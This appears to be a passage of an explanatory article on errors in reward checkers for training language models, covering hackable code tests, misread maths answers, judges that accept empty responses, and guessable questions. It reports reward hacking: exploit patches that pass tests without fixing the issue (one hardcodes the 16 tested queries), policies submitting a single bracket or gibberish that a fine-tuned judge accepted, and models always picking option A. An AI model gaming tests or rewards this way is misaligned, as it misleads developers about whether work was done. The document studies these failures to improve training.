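| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

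The 480 tasks are 66% of the set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the tasks, the only specific repair was to the grading files, and many of those changes stopped the checker from running tests unrelated to the task.

One of the 34 tasks with incomplete tests required a cache, which stores data so that a program can retrieve it quickly. Its tests covered only what happened when something went wrong, so a patch could pass with a "store" function that stored nothing and a "retrieve" function that always reported failure. The engineers had decided not to write new tests, so they removed 33 of the 34 tasks. They added one check to the other.

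### Wrong patches in training data

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) audits training data directly. It defines an *exploit* as a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference patch, and calls a task *hackable* if its tests accept an exploit. A patch can count as an exploit whether or not the model was trying to cheat. Some correct patches also count, because two correct programs can behave differently where the task doesn't specify what to do.

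The first experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan gave a language model the issue, the tests that a patch had to make pass and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. The model had to propose up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran these patches and compared those that passed the tests to the reference patch.

Rajan first removed patches that matched the reference patch except for spacing and comments. For the rest, a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of them the issue described. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference patch, to remove inputs that gave inconsistent results, and once on each candidate patch.

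| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Tasks with a difference on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference lines, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The last row is closer to ordinary training, in which the policy can't see the reference patch. The tasks were the first 50 in the dataset, except for one whose reference patch did not pass, and they came from only two of the dataset's 12 projects.

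Some of the exploits were plausible partial fixes. In one task, a function for comparing software versions crashed on "1.14dev". One patch removed "dev" from the end of the version name, so the function handled "1.14dev" but still crashed on "1.14rc1". Other exploits were plainly written to pass the tests, such as a function that returned the text "memoryview" for any memoryview input.

The first version of the audit reported that 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) were hackable. Comparison with the reference patch showed that on three of those tasks, the only patches that passed were copies of the real fix, so the supposed attack had solved the problem. Removing those three tasks from the count left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4% of the 49.

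For the second experiment, Rajan examined 5,016 *trajectories*, or records of a model's work on a task, from the SWE-smith project. Its developers had kept these trajectories because their patches passed the tests, and had trained a model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, to imitate them. This procedure is simpler than GRPO, but the tests still determined which attempts the model learned from.

Rajan recovered patches from 3,973 trajectories, of which 280 matched the reference patch and 3,693 differed. Rajan then audited one differing patch per task in 12 software projects and got a usable result for 873. Of those 873, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference patch on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue described.

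The 19.4% is larger than the share of patches that were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Harmless differences included the order of results and formatting. The 60 wrong patches are 6.9% of the 873. A second model agreed on 56 of them and judged another 32 to be wrong, so the estimate is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either one is enough. No person labelled any of these patches. Rajan calls the 19.4% an upper bound, but a script with so few inputs can also miss faults.

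The wrong patches included one that left a login service no longer checking whether the connection was secure, and one that left a program loading only 400 of the 589 components it was supposed to load. The model had learned from these patches as examples of successful work.

The same procedure gave similar results for trajectories from R2E-Gym, another set of programming tasks. Of 485 patches, 16.7% differed on a case from the issue, and the first reviewing model judged 5.4% to be wrong. In a sample of 384 successful attempts from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, the rate was 2.3%, or nine patches. Two of the nine came from tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work in the same pull request, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn the full reward.

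These rates are much lower than the one in *TestJack*, where Yao and colleagues rejected 34.4% of the 4,487 passing attempts they examined on five benchmarks. To reject an attempt, they required a new test that the attempt failed and the reference solution passed. The test also had to check something the task asked for, and a second AI agent judged whether it was fair. The rejections lowered the share of all attempts counted as successful from 50.6% to 33.2%.

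The two studies also differ on DeepSWE, a benchmark both examined. *TestJack* rejected 43.5% of passing attempts, whereas Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches out of 1,344, or 0.9%. Rajan found that 542 of these patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions required, but confirmed a patch as wrong only if two model reviewers and a third, stricter review all agreed. The studies used different attempts and models, so this isn't an exact comparison, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how they decided which differences count as errors.

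### Repairing a test suite

One remedy is to write a new test for each wrong patch that someone finds. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to do this for tasks from the first experiment, then ran each new test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some imported code from the wrong place. One checked that a function decoded special characters for a web page, when the function was supposed to encode them.

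If a developer added such a test to the suite, it would reject the known correct solution. This would replace a false positive with a false negative, and might make the task's reward impossible to earn. The 105 tests came from only 11 tasks and one fairly old model, so 61.9% is not a general failure rate for model-written tests.

Asking another model whether a test worked was unreliable. Across four versions of the repair process, Rajan could check 61 cases in which a model judged that a new test blocked an exploit, and the judgement was wrong in 30. In one version, the model's judgements implied that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

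Repairs worked better when Rajan required every new test to pass on the reference patch and fail on the wrong one. A later, larger search of the SWE-smith trajectories brought the number of confirmed wrong patches to 324, and the process produced a working test for 290 of them.

These repairs only cover faults that somebody has already found. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and a second engineer checked each repaired instruction by solving the task from the text alone. Rajan later had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack a sample of 100 tasks from the benchmark, and the model still found exploits for 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries according to general rules, but instead it contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

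## Why do answer checkers misread final answers?

A maths checker has to determine whether the policy's final answer means the same thing as the reference answer, whereas unit tests check what a program does when it runs. A policy can therefore solve a maths problem correctly and receive no reward because it wrote the answer in a form that the checker doesn't recognise.

Suppose a problem is to find the probability of getting exactly four questions right by guessing every answer on a seven-question quiz with five options per question. The reference answer is 448/15625, and the policy ends its solution with the exact decimal equivalent, 0.028672, in a box. As in the sum-of-primes example, the checker extracts the boxed text and compares it with the reference answer. Before comparing them, it usually *normalises* the text, which means removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as extra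 spaces.

A *rule-based checker* does all of this with rules that programmers wrote in advance. The simplest kind compares the two answers character by character. "0.028672" and "448/15625" are equal but written differently, so this correct solution earns 0. A better checker calculates both values and gives the solution 1.

### Where the steps go wrong

A checker can pick out the wrong text before it compares anything. If the quiz solution boxes 448/15625 and then boxes 35, the number of combinations, in a closing remark, a checker that takes the last box will read the answer as 35. The *Tulu 3* checker could make a similar mistake because it took the last number in the response.

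Normalising an answer can remove too little or too much. A checker that keeps units may reject 18.8 when the reference answer is 18.8°. If programmers fix this by deleting all units, the checker will accept "3 minutes" for "3 hours" but still reject "180 minutes". It has to convert units to get all three cases right.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that may reject 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. Comparing the characters fails here, but plain fractions are easy to compare exactly, and these two are equal because 12 × 3 = 36 × 1. If the question asked for a fraction in lowest terms, though, a teacher would probably mark 12/36 wrong.

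Rounded answers are harder to check. If the reference answer is 600/7 and the policy writes 85.71, they differ by one part in 20,000. A checker can allow for this with a *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as a match. But 20,001 also differs from 20,000 by one part in 20,000, and in a counting problem it would be wrong.

A checker can compare two algebraic expressions by subtracting one from the other and testing whether the difference simplifies to zero, but it must first parse the notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the diagonals of a polygon with n sides. The reference answer used the symbol C, with n and 4 attached, for the number of ways to choose four of the n corners. The policy wrote the same quantity as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, and the checker rejected it. In another example, the checker rejected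 45° because the reference answer was π/4, the same angle in radians.

Some answers can't be interpreted without the question. For example, "(1, 2)" can mean a point or all the numbers between 1 and 2. Order matters for the coordinates of a point but not for the solutions of an equation, so a checker that ignores order will accept some wrong points, and one that requires a particular order will reject some correct lists of solutions.

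### When the reference answer is at fault

Reading final answers more accurately doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong. If the answer key gives 75 as the sum of the primes below 20, even a perfect comparison rejects the correct answer, 77, and rewards any policy that makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. A single wrong reference answer produces both false negatives and false positives every time the problem comes up in training.

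A reference answer can also be correct but incomplete. If a question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30 and the key stores only 23, the checker will reject 29. A developer could store both answers, or write a small program that accepts any prime in the range. But some questions have too many valid answers to list, and a developer may not notice that a question has more than one.

There is little evidence on how common wrong reference answers are. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that two reviewing models identified three questions with wrong reference answers in one large maths dataset. The review was meant to find misread answers rather than faulty keys, so this is not an estimate of how many the dataset contains.

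The usual way of measuring a checker's errors also tends to miss wrong reference answers. Huang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o label answers as correct or incorrect by comparing each one with the reference answer, without solving the problem. If the reference answer was wrong, the label would normally be wrong too, and a checker that agreed with it would count as accurate. Error rates measured this way show how well a checker reads answers, assuming the reference answers are right.

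### What the 38% figure measures

Xu and colleagues had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, attempt each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times. The dataset contains more than 250,000 maths problems with reference answers. They then ran Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, on the responses and kept only the ones that contained a boxed answer and that the checker had rejected, about 226,000 in total.

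Two other language models compared each rejected response with the reference answer. The researchers counted a rejection as a false negative only if both models judged the response correct. About 87,000 rejections, or 38.5%, met this condition. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and agreed with the models on 199.

The 38.5% is therefore the share of *rejected* answers that were correct. The wording in the paper's abstract, that over 38% of the model's responses "suffer from false negatives", is easy to misread as a share of all responses. Four attempts at each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses, and only about 9% of those were mistakenly rejected.

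This figure also differs from the usual "false negative rate", which is the share of *correct* answers that the checker rejected. If the checker accepted the other roughly 774,000 responses and all of them were correct, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%. This estimate is rough, partly because an unknown number of the other responses had no boxed answer.

The two percentages can be very different for the same checker. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong answer and 10% of correct ones. If a policy gets 80 of 100 problems right, the checker rejects 8 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so 29% of its rejections are mistakes. If a weaker policy gets 20 right, the checker rejects 2 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, and only 2% of its rejections are mistakes.

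Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into seven broad types and 31 narrower ones, using a language model to label them. The most common cause was ordinary language in one answer or the other, followed by formatting and then by differences in mathematical notation. Their examples include:

| Difference | Reference answer | Policy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Any odd number of participants | odd |
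| Named variables | 16, 3, 1, 1 | w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1 |
| Missing unit | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Interval or inequality | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Two solutions in one expression | 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 |
| Name of an arbitrary whole number | … + πk | … + nπ |
| Rounding | 1.27% | 1.3% |

Most of these are clearly the same answer. Whether the last one counts depends on how much precision the question required, and a strict marker might reject it. The 38.5% figure therefore depends partly on how lenient the two reviewing models were.

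### What repairing the errors did to training

Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, also called TinyV, to catch these errors. It checks an answer only after Prime Verifier has rejected it, and can overturn the rejection. Using TinyV added about 6% to the cost of training.

They then used GRPO to train two models on 5,000 problems, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. The largest gains were on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the researchers had chosen because their answers are hard to check:

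| Model and test | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four tests | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of four tests | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Of the other three tests, both models improved by one point on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, but each got slightly worse on one of the remaining two. The researchers had selected the 5,000 training problems for producing false negatives, so the gains would probably be smaller with a more typical set.

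Cai and colleagues found a less consistent benefit when they trained on DeepScaleR, a set of problems whose answers are mostly easy to check. They sent about a tenth of the rule-based checker's rejections to TinyV, which overturned 23% of those in a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That model averaged 30.1% on six tests with these second checks and 31.6% without them. Of the three other models they trained, one did slightly better with second checks and two did worse. Results improved when they also used the second checks to estimate the false negative rate and adjusted the training procedure to match.

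### Three rule-based checkers compared

Huang and colleagues measured the share of correct answers that rule-based checkers accept, called *recall*. A recall of 90% means the checker rejects one correct answer in ten. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four maths datasets and later added a dataset of general science questions. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and two people who marked 1,000 examples agreed with it closely.

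The table gives each checker's recall on answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

| Dataset | Verl checker | Qwen-Math checker | Hugging Face checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

The Verl checker mostly compares characters. The other two perform better largely because they can interpret LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models write formulas. All three do poorly on the science questions, whose answers are more varied and less structured. Even the best rejects 42% of correct answers on that dataset.

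These checkers' *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 98% on every dataset. A rule-based checker accepts an answer only if one of its rules shows a match, and programmers can write those rules cautiously. But cautious rules also reject correct answers in forms that the programmers didn't anticipate.

### A language model as the second reader

A language model can recognise many equivalent answers without a specific rule for each. Huang and colleagues tested a *hybrid checker*, which works in the same way as TinyV. The Hugging Face checker reads the answer first, and a language model reconsiders it only if the rules reject it. For every 1,000 correct answers to Skywork-OR1 problems, their precision and recall figures imply the following errors:

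| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face rules alone | 123 | 11 |
| Rules plus DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 97 | 44 |
| Rules plus the same model after fine-tuning | 67 | 40 |
| Rules plus general-verifier | 24 | 20 |

In the second row, the extra reader recovers 26 correct answers but also accepts 33 wrong ones. The checkers in the last two rows are models with additional training. The researchers produced R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B from the model in the row above it, while General-verifier comes from another research group. Both look like improvements on this fixed set of answers.

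Some of the gains carried over to training. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained on DeepScaleR averaged 55.0% on six maths tests with the rules alone, and 57.3% with the ordinary DeepSeek model as a second checker. The second checker increased training time by about a quarter.

With the fine-tuned checker, the same policy reached only 55.6% at its best. After about 450 rounds of training, its reward suddenly rose, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as "{", or long gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct. By the end of the run, answer quality had collapsed.

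The same thing happened on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the policy's best average was 55.5% with the fine-tuned checker and 58.7% with the rules alone. After training on the science questions, the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science, slightly below the 36.4% it scored before this training.

The fine-tuned checker had looked better than the original on the fixed set because that set contained ordinary attempts at the problems, which almost never consist of a single bracket. A policy's answers change during training, and if the checker wrongly accepts one, training makes that answer more common.

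The original DeepSeek model was vulnerable too, although no policy exploited it in these runs. When Huang and colleagues tested it with empty symbols in place of answers, it accepted 23.6% of them, while the fine-tuned version accepted 29.5%. They suggest their policies weren't capable enough to find the weakness. A training run without visible cheating is therefore only limited evidence that a checker is safe.

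They had more success with xVerify-3B-Ia, a checker that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. It accepted 0.2% of the empty symbols, and in a training run that used it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. The researchers think a misleading answer has more opportunity to affect the verdict when the checker writes out its reasoning, though they also suggest that training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones helps it ignore irrelevant text.

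### Empty answers that pass

Larger models can make the same mistake. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the problem when one of their own training runs collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was much larger than the checkers above. It used the question and a reference answer to decide whether the policy's response was correct. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept accepting them even though many were just openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

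The researchers then gave several judges questions from five datasets, along with ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon and the sentence "Let's solve this problem step by step." Every acceptance was therefore a false positive.

| Judge | Average acceptance of the ten responses | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
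| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| General-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |

All of these judges except General-verifier did well on ordinary answers. On VerifyBench, which tests checkers against human labels, the other five were right at least 92% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was right 94.3% of the time. General-verifier was right only about 68% of the time, and Math-Verify, the Hugging Face checker, 67%. A developer using this score alone would choose the Qwen model over Math-Verify, even though the Qwen model accepts most empty answers. A rule-based checker should reject a colon when the reference answer is a number, because a colon has no numerical value.

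Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions made it accept far fewer empty answers in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average acceptance of empty answers fell from 87.6% to zero. On a dataset of more general questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Perhaps a judge that sees the question starts to solve it, and then mistakes its own solution for the policy's. But a judge without the question can't tell whether "(1, 2)" is a point or an interval.

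This complicates the result from Huang and colleagues. They gave the question to their fine-tuned checker but not to the original model, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason the policy exploited only the fine-tuned checker. Giving the checker the question can't fully explain the difference either, because xVerify also received it and resisted the attacks.

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to reject empty openings. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this data accepted ten empty responses only 0.1% of the time on average, although none of the ten had appeared in the added examples. It was 94.5% accurate on VerifyBench, so it had not become stricter with ordinary answers. This shows that a judge can learn to resist a known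 type of attack, but the researchers did not test it against a policy that was training to find new ones.

Overall, replacing the rules with a judge seems riskier than adding a second reader. Cai and colleagues trained four models with rewards that came directly from a language-model judge. All four had a lower average score than with the rule-based checker:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge |
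|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |

The Llama model finished below its starting point. These results come from models from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may well make fewer mistakes, but they would still face the same tradeoff. A checker that accepts more forms of an answer will reject fewer correct answers but give the policy more ways to earn reward with a wrong one.

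### Why a game program doesn't have to read

AlphaZero doesn't have this problem because it doesn't write its moves as text, so there is nothing to extract or normalise. In Go, it chooses from a fixed list of 362 entries, each standing for a different move, and the program blocks illegal moves.

Even under the fixed rules of chess, a language model that writes out its moves can produce something illegal or unreadable, which is why *ChessArena* allows it several retries. A written move can also be ambiguous. "Nd2" means that a knight moves to the square d2, but if two knights can reach that square, the text doesn't identify which one should move. A chess program can reject the text and request another move, whereas a maths checker usually has to give the attempt a reward of 0 or 1 as it stands.

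Developers can make maths more like a game by restricting the form of the answers. The AIME competition requires a whole number from 0 to 999, which removes almost all the difficulties with units, intervals and wording, but many worthwhile problems don't have such an answer. Xu and colleagues compared training on 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR with training on 5,000 harder-to-check problems of their own, using Prime Verifier for both. The Qwen2.5-7B model scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on the DeepScaleR problems and 58.6% after training on the harder-to-check ones, although the two sets may differ in other ways too. A short list of possible answers also makes the policy more likely to get the right one by chance.

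## How much reward can guessing earn?

A policy that picks a letter at random on a four-option question earns the reward a quarter of the time. The checker works correctly in these cases because the chosen option matches the reference answer, even though the policy hasn't solved the problem.

The *guess rate*, g, is the chance that an attempt without a sound solution still gives the accepted answer. It depends heavily on the *answer space*, the set of answers that the question leaves open. If the policy finds a sound solution with probability s, and sound solutions always earn the reward, then the chance of reward is s + (1 − s)g. For a policy that finds a sound solution 10% of the time and otherwise guesses evenly, this gives:

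| Answer space | Guess rate | Chance of reward | Share of rewards that come from guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 55% | 82% |
| Four options | 25% | 32.5% | 69% |
| Ten options | 10% | 19% | 47% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 10.1% | about 1% |

Guesses earn a larger share of the rewards on hard questions. If a policy soundly solves only 1% of four-option questions and guesses evenly on the rest, 96% of its rewards come from guesses. The same formula also gives the share of questions solved when the pass rate is known. If a policy passes 40% of four-option questions and guesses evenly on those it can't solve, it soundly solves only (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20% of the questions.

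GRPO rewards a lucky guess as much as a real solution. Suppose the policy can't solve a four-option question and guesses at random in a group of eight attempts. At least one guess is right in 90% of these groups. If two are right, each gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as two real solutions would. If the answer could be any integer from 0 to 999, fewer than 1% of groups would contain a lucky guess, and the policy would learn nothing from the rest.

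### Why real guesses beat blind ones

A policy can usually do better than the table shows, because the table was calculated as if every possible answer were equally likely. Whole-number answers, for instance, tend to be small. Suppose one answer in ten in a training set lies between 1 and 10. A policy that always picks evenly from that range is right 1% of the time, ten times as often as one that picks evenly from 0 to 999.

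Symmetry also helps with guessing. If a problem asks for the largest value of xy + yz + zx when x + y + z = 3, the obvious case to try is x = y = z = 1. This gives 3, which is correct, although one case doesn't prove that no other gives more. If question writers have a habit of making the correct option the longest, a policy can pick it without knowing anything about the subject.

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are called *distractors*. If two of the three distractors are absurd, ruling them out raises the guess rate from 25% to 50%. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. When its reasoning is wrong, the policy picks at random with probability λ, and otherwise it chooses the correct option with probability q, which is high if the distractors are weak. With n options, the guess rate is (1 − λ)q + λ/n.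 If λ = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the guess rate is 42.5% with four options and 35% with ten. Adding options reduces only the λ/n term, unless the new options are tempting enough to lower q.

Some questions let the policy test a guess before submitting it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near that value until six of them gave the right product. The answer was correct, but the researchers count this as a shortcut because the problem was supposed to test number theory. A policy that can check its candidates can make many guesses in one attempt, so a huge answer space does little to prevent successful guessing.

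How often guessing succeeds also depends on the model. Ren and colleagues had a panel of models examine 3,528 solutions to hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry, and flag those that replaced an essential step with a guess, a search or some other shortcut. Their figures imply that about 7% of the flagged solutions by GPT-4.1 reached the correct answer, and about 46% of those by the newer GPT-5.5. These rates are rough, since the panel agreed with human experts only about 75% of the time. The researchers also suspect that whole-number answers are easier to search for than formulas, but they call this pattern suggestive rather than causal.

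### Removing and rewriting questions

Developers can leave out questions that are easy to guess. Guo and colleagues list Kimi k1.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the projects that dropped or rewrote multiple-choice questions. Its developers also removed true-or-false and proof questions. A proof has no short final answer to compare, so a checker that read only the last line would accept almost anything.

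They also removed questions that a model could answer correctly within a few tries without writing any reasoning. This tests the guess rate directly, whatever causes it. If the model gets eight tries, a question with a guess rate of g is kept with probability (1 − g)⁸. That probability is 10% when the model guesses blindly among four options and 99% when it guesses blindly among a thousand whole numbers. A question that the model guesses 5% of the time is kept about two-thirds of the time, so the filter misses many moderately guessable questions.

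All of these filters discard good material. Removing proofs takes out the part of mathematics where reasoning matters most. Removing multiple-choice questions takes out most of the available exam material in subjects such as medicine. Testing whether the model can answer without reasoning doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge, so this filter also removes questions the model answers correctly because it knows the subject.

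Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, selected or rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number. Rewriting let them keep more problems, and they ended up with about 17,000. They wanted answers that a checker could parse easily and don't mention guessing, but the change also makes the set of possible answers large.

One example asks for the smallest possible value of x, given x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0. The stored answer was 11 − 2√6. A language model rewrote the question to state that the answer has the form k − m√n and ask for k + m + n, so the new reference answer was 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

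The example also shows that such a conversion can hide an error in the original answer. The equation, as printed, describes a circle with centre (11, 8) and radius √72, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2, not the stored value. Converting the correct answer also gives 11 + 6 + 2 = 19, so a policy that made the same mistake as the answer key would get the same reward as one that solved the problem.

The conversion can also reject correct work. The number 11 − 6√2 is equal to 11 − 3√8, which also has the required form but gives 22. Most solvers would simplify the root, but the new question doesn't require it. The new question also gives a hint that the original didn't, that the answer contains a square root. Sums of a few small numbers are small, so a good guesser would be right considerably more often than one time in a thousand.

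In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on finance, with much of their data coming from multiple-choice exams. To prevent guessing, they had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the questions without options, sometimes turning the options of one question into several new questions. They kept only questions that made a single clear request, contained the necessary information, and had a correct solution and an answer that was easy to compare. About 32,000 questions passed.

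Some questions make no sense without their options. Without its options, "Which of these numbers is prime: 21, 27, 29 or 33?" becomes "Which number is prime?", which has infinitely many answers. Guo and colleagues tested a similar filter, which rejects questions with wording such as "which of the following", "EXCEPT" or "best describes". Such filters tend to remove questions about comparing several plausible answers, which is often what an examiner wanted to test. Requiring an answer that is easy to compare also removes questions whose answers take a sentence to state. A careless rewrite can also make guessing easier. For example, changing the question about the four numbers to "Is 29 prime?" raises the guess rate from 25% to 50%.

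### More options or better ones?

Guo and colleagues argue that rewriting also wastes the distractors, which experts often design around common mistakes. They tested how the options affect training on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. They took 9,417 questions with ten options, used 8,004 of them for training and kept the rest for testing. By removing distractors at random, they made versions with two, four, six and eight options, then trained two models on each version and tested them on all five:

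| Options in training | Blind guess rate | Llama-3.1-8B, average of five tests | Llama-3.1-8B, ten-option test | Qwen2-7B, average of five tests | Qwen2-7B, ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63.1% | 52.4% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 65.5% | 56.2% | 59.2% | 48.6% |
| 6 | 17% | 66.1% | 57.9% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 65.9% | 58.2% | 57.2% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 65.8% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 50.1% |

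In these runs, going from four options to ten cut the blind guess rate from 25% to 10% but barely changed the models' average scores. The Llama model gained 0.3 points and the Qwen model lost 0.4.

A mismatch between the number of options in training and testing had a larger effect. On the two-option test, the Qwen model scored 77.6% after training with two options but only 68.7% after training with ten. On the ten-option test, training with ten options was better. The researchers think that the policy adapts too closely to the number of choices it sees. When they used a language model to add distractors to two-option questions until each had ten options, the Qwen model's score on the ten-option test rose from 46.7% to about 51%, as good as with the original ten options. The Llama model's score rose too, but made up only part of the difference.

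The quality of the distractors also mattered. The researchers had a model answer each question eight times and noted which wrong option it chose most often. They then made two-option questions with either the most tempting distractor or the least tempting one. Both versions have the same blind guess rate of 50%, but the scores on the ten-option test differed:

| Distractor in the two-option training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
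|---|---|---|
| Least tempting | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Most tempting | 53.2% | 47.0% |

With the least tempting distractors, the policies soon answered many questions correctly in every attempt and wrote shorter responses. GRPO learns nothing from a question once every attempt at it succeeds. But the most tempting distractors were only slightly better than random ones, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the very weak ones.

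Guo and colleagues also measured lucky answers directly. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to find responses that chose the correct option despite flawed reasoning, and people verified its judgements. The share of such responses fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. Since training with ten options hardly improved the average scores, a lower rate of lucky rewards doesn't guarantee a better policy.

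Their own method replaces weak distractors one at a time. A model writes a new distractor, and the new one stays if it attracts more wrong answers than the weakest existing one. The researchers applied seven rounds of this to about 10,000 medical exam questions and compared the result with several ways of removing the options. The table shows average scores on five medical tests:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
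|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original options | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions left out | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Rewritten by a model as open questions | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| Weak distractors replaced | 42.6% | 51.9% |

Removing the options from the training questions raised the Llama model's score by about a point and didn't help the Qwen model. Better distractors helped both. But four of the five tests were multiple-choice, which favours models trained in that format. On PubMedQA, which the researchers treat as a short-answer test, the Llama model did slightly better after training on open questions.

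A model that writes tempting distractors may write one that is also correct. In a sample of 5,000 questions, the model proposed a distractor equivalent to the correct answer for 222, such as "thiamine" when the answer was "vitamin B1". A separate check caught these. Without it, the answer checker would have rejected some correct choices.

### When the answer is always A

A guess can beat chance if the answers follow a pattern. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested an extreme case. They turned school-level word problems into four-option questions and used GRPO to train ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A, so a policy could earn every reward without reading the question, even though an audit of the answer key would have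 found no errors.

The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as random guessing. It got 67% right when its training questions also had shuffled options. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 31% and chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, although choosing A would have earned them the same reward. Size can't fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B was one of the larger models in the study.

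The training schedule may have encouraged the shortcut. In the first stage, the models gave only a letter, and they didn't write their reasoning before the answer until the last stage.

Some models could still do the arithmetic. In one problem, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that an $11 juice box costs $2 more than a $9 one. The $2 answer was option D, but the model chose A. Mishra and colleagues estimate that Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the right answer but chose a wrong option on 66% of the test questions, using a language model as the judge. The estimate was 19% with a stricter check that looked only at the last number in the reasoning.

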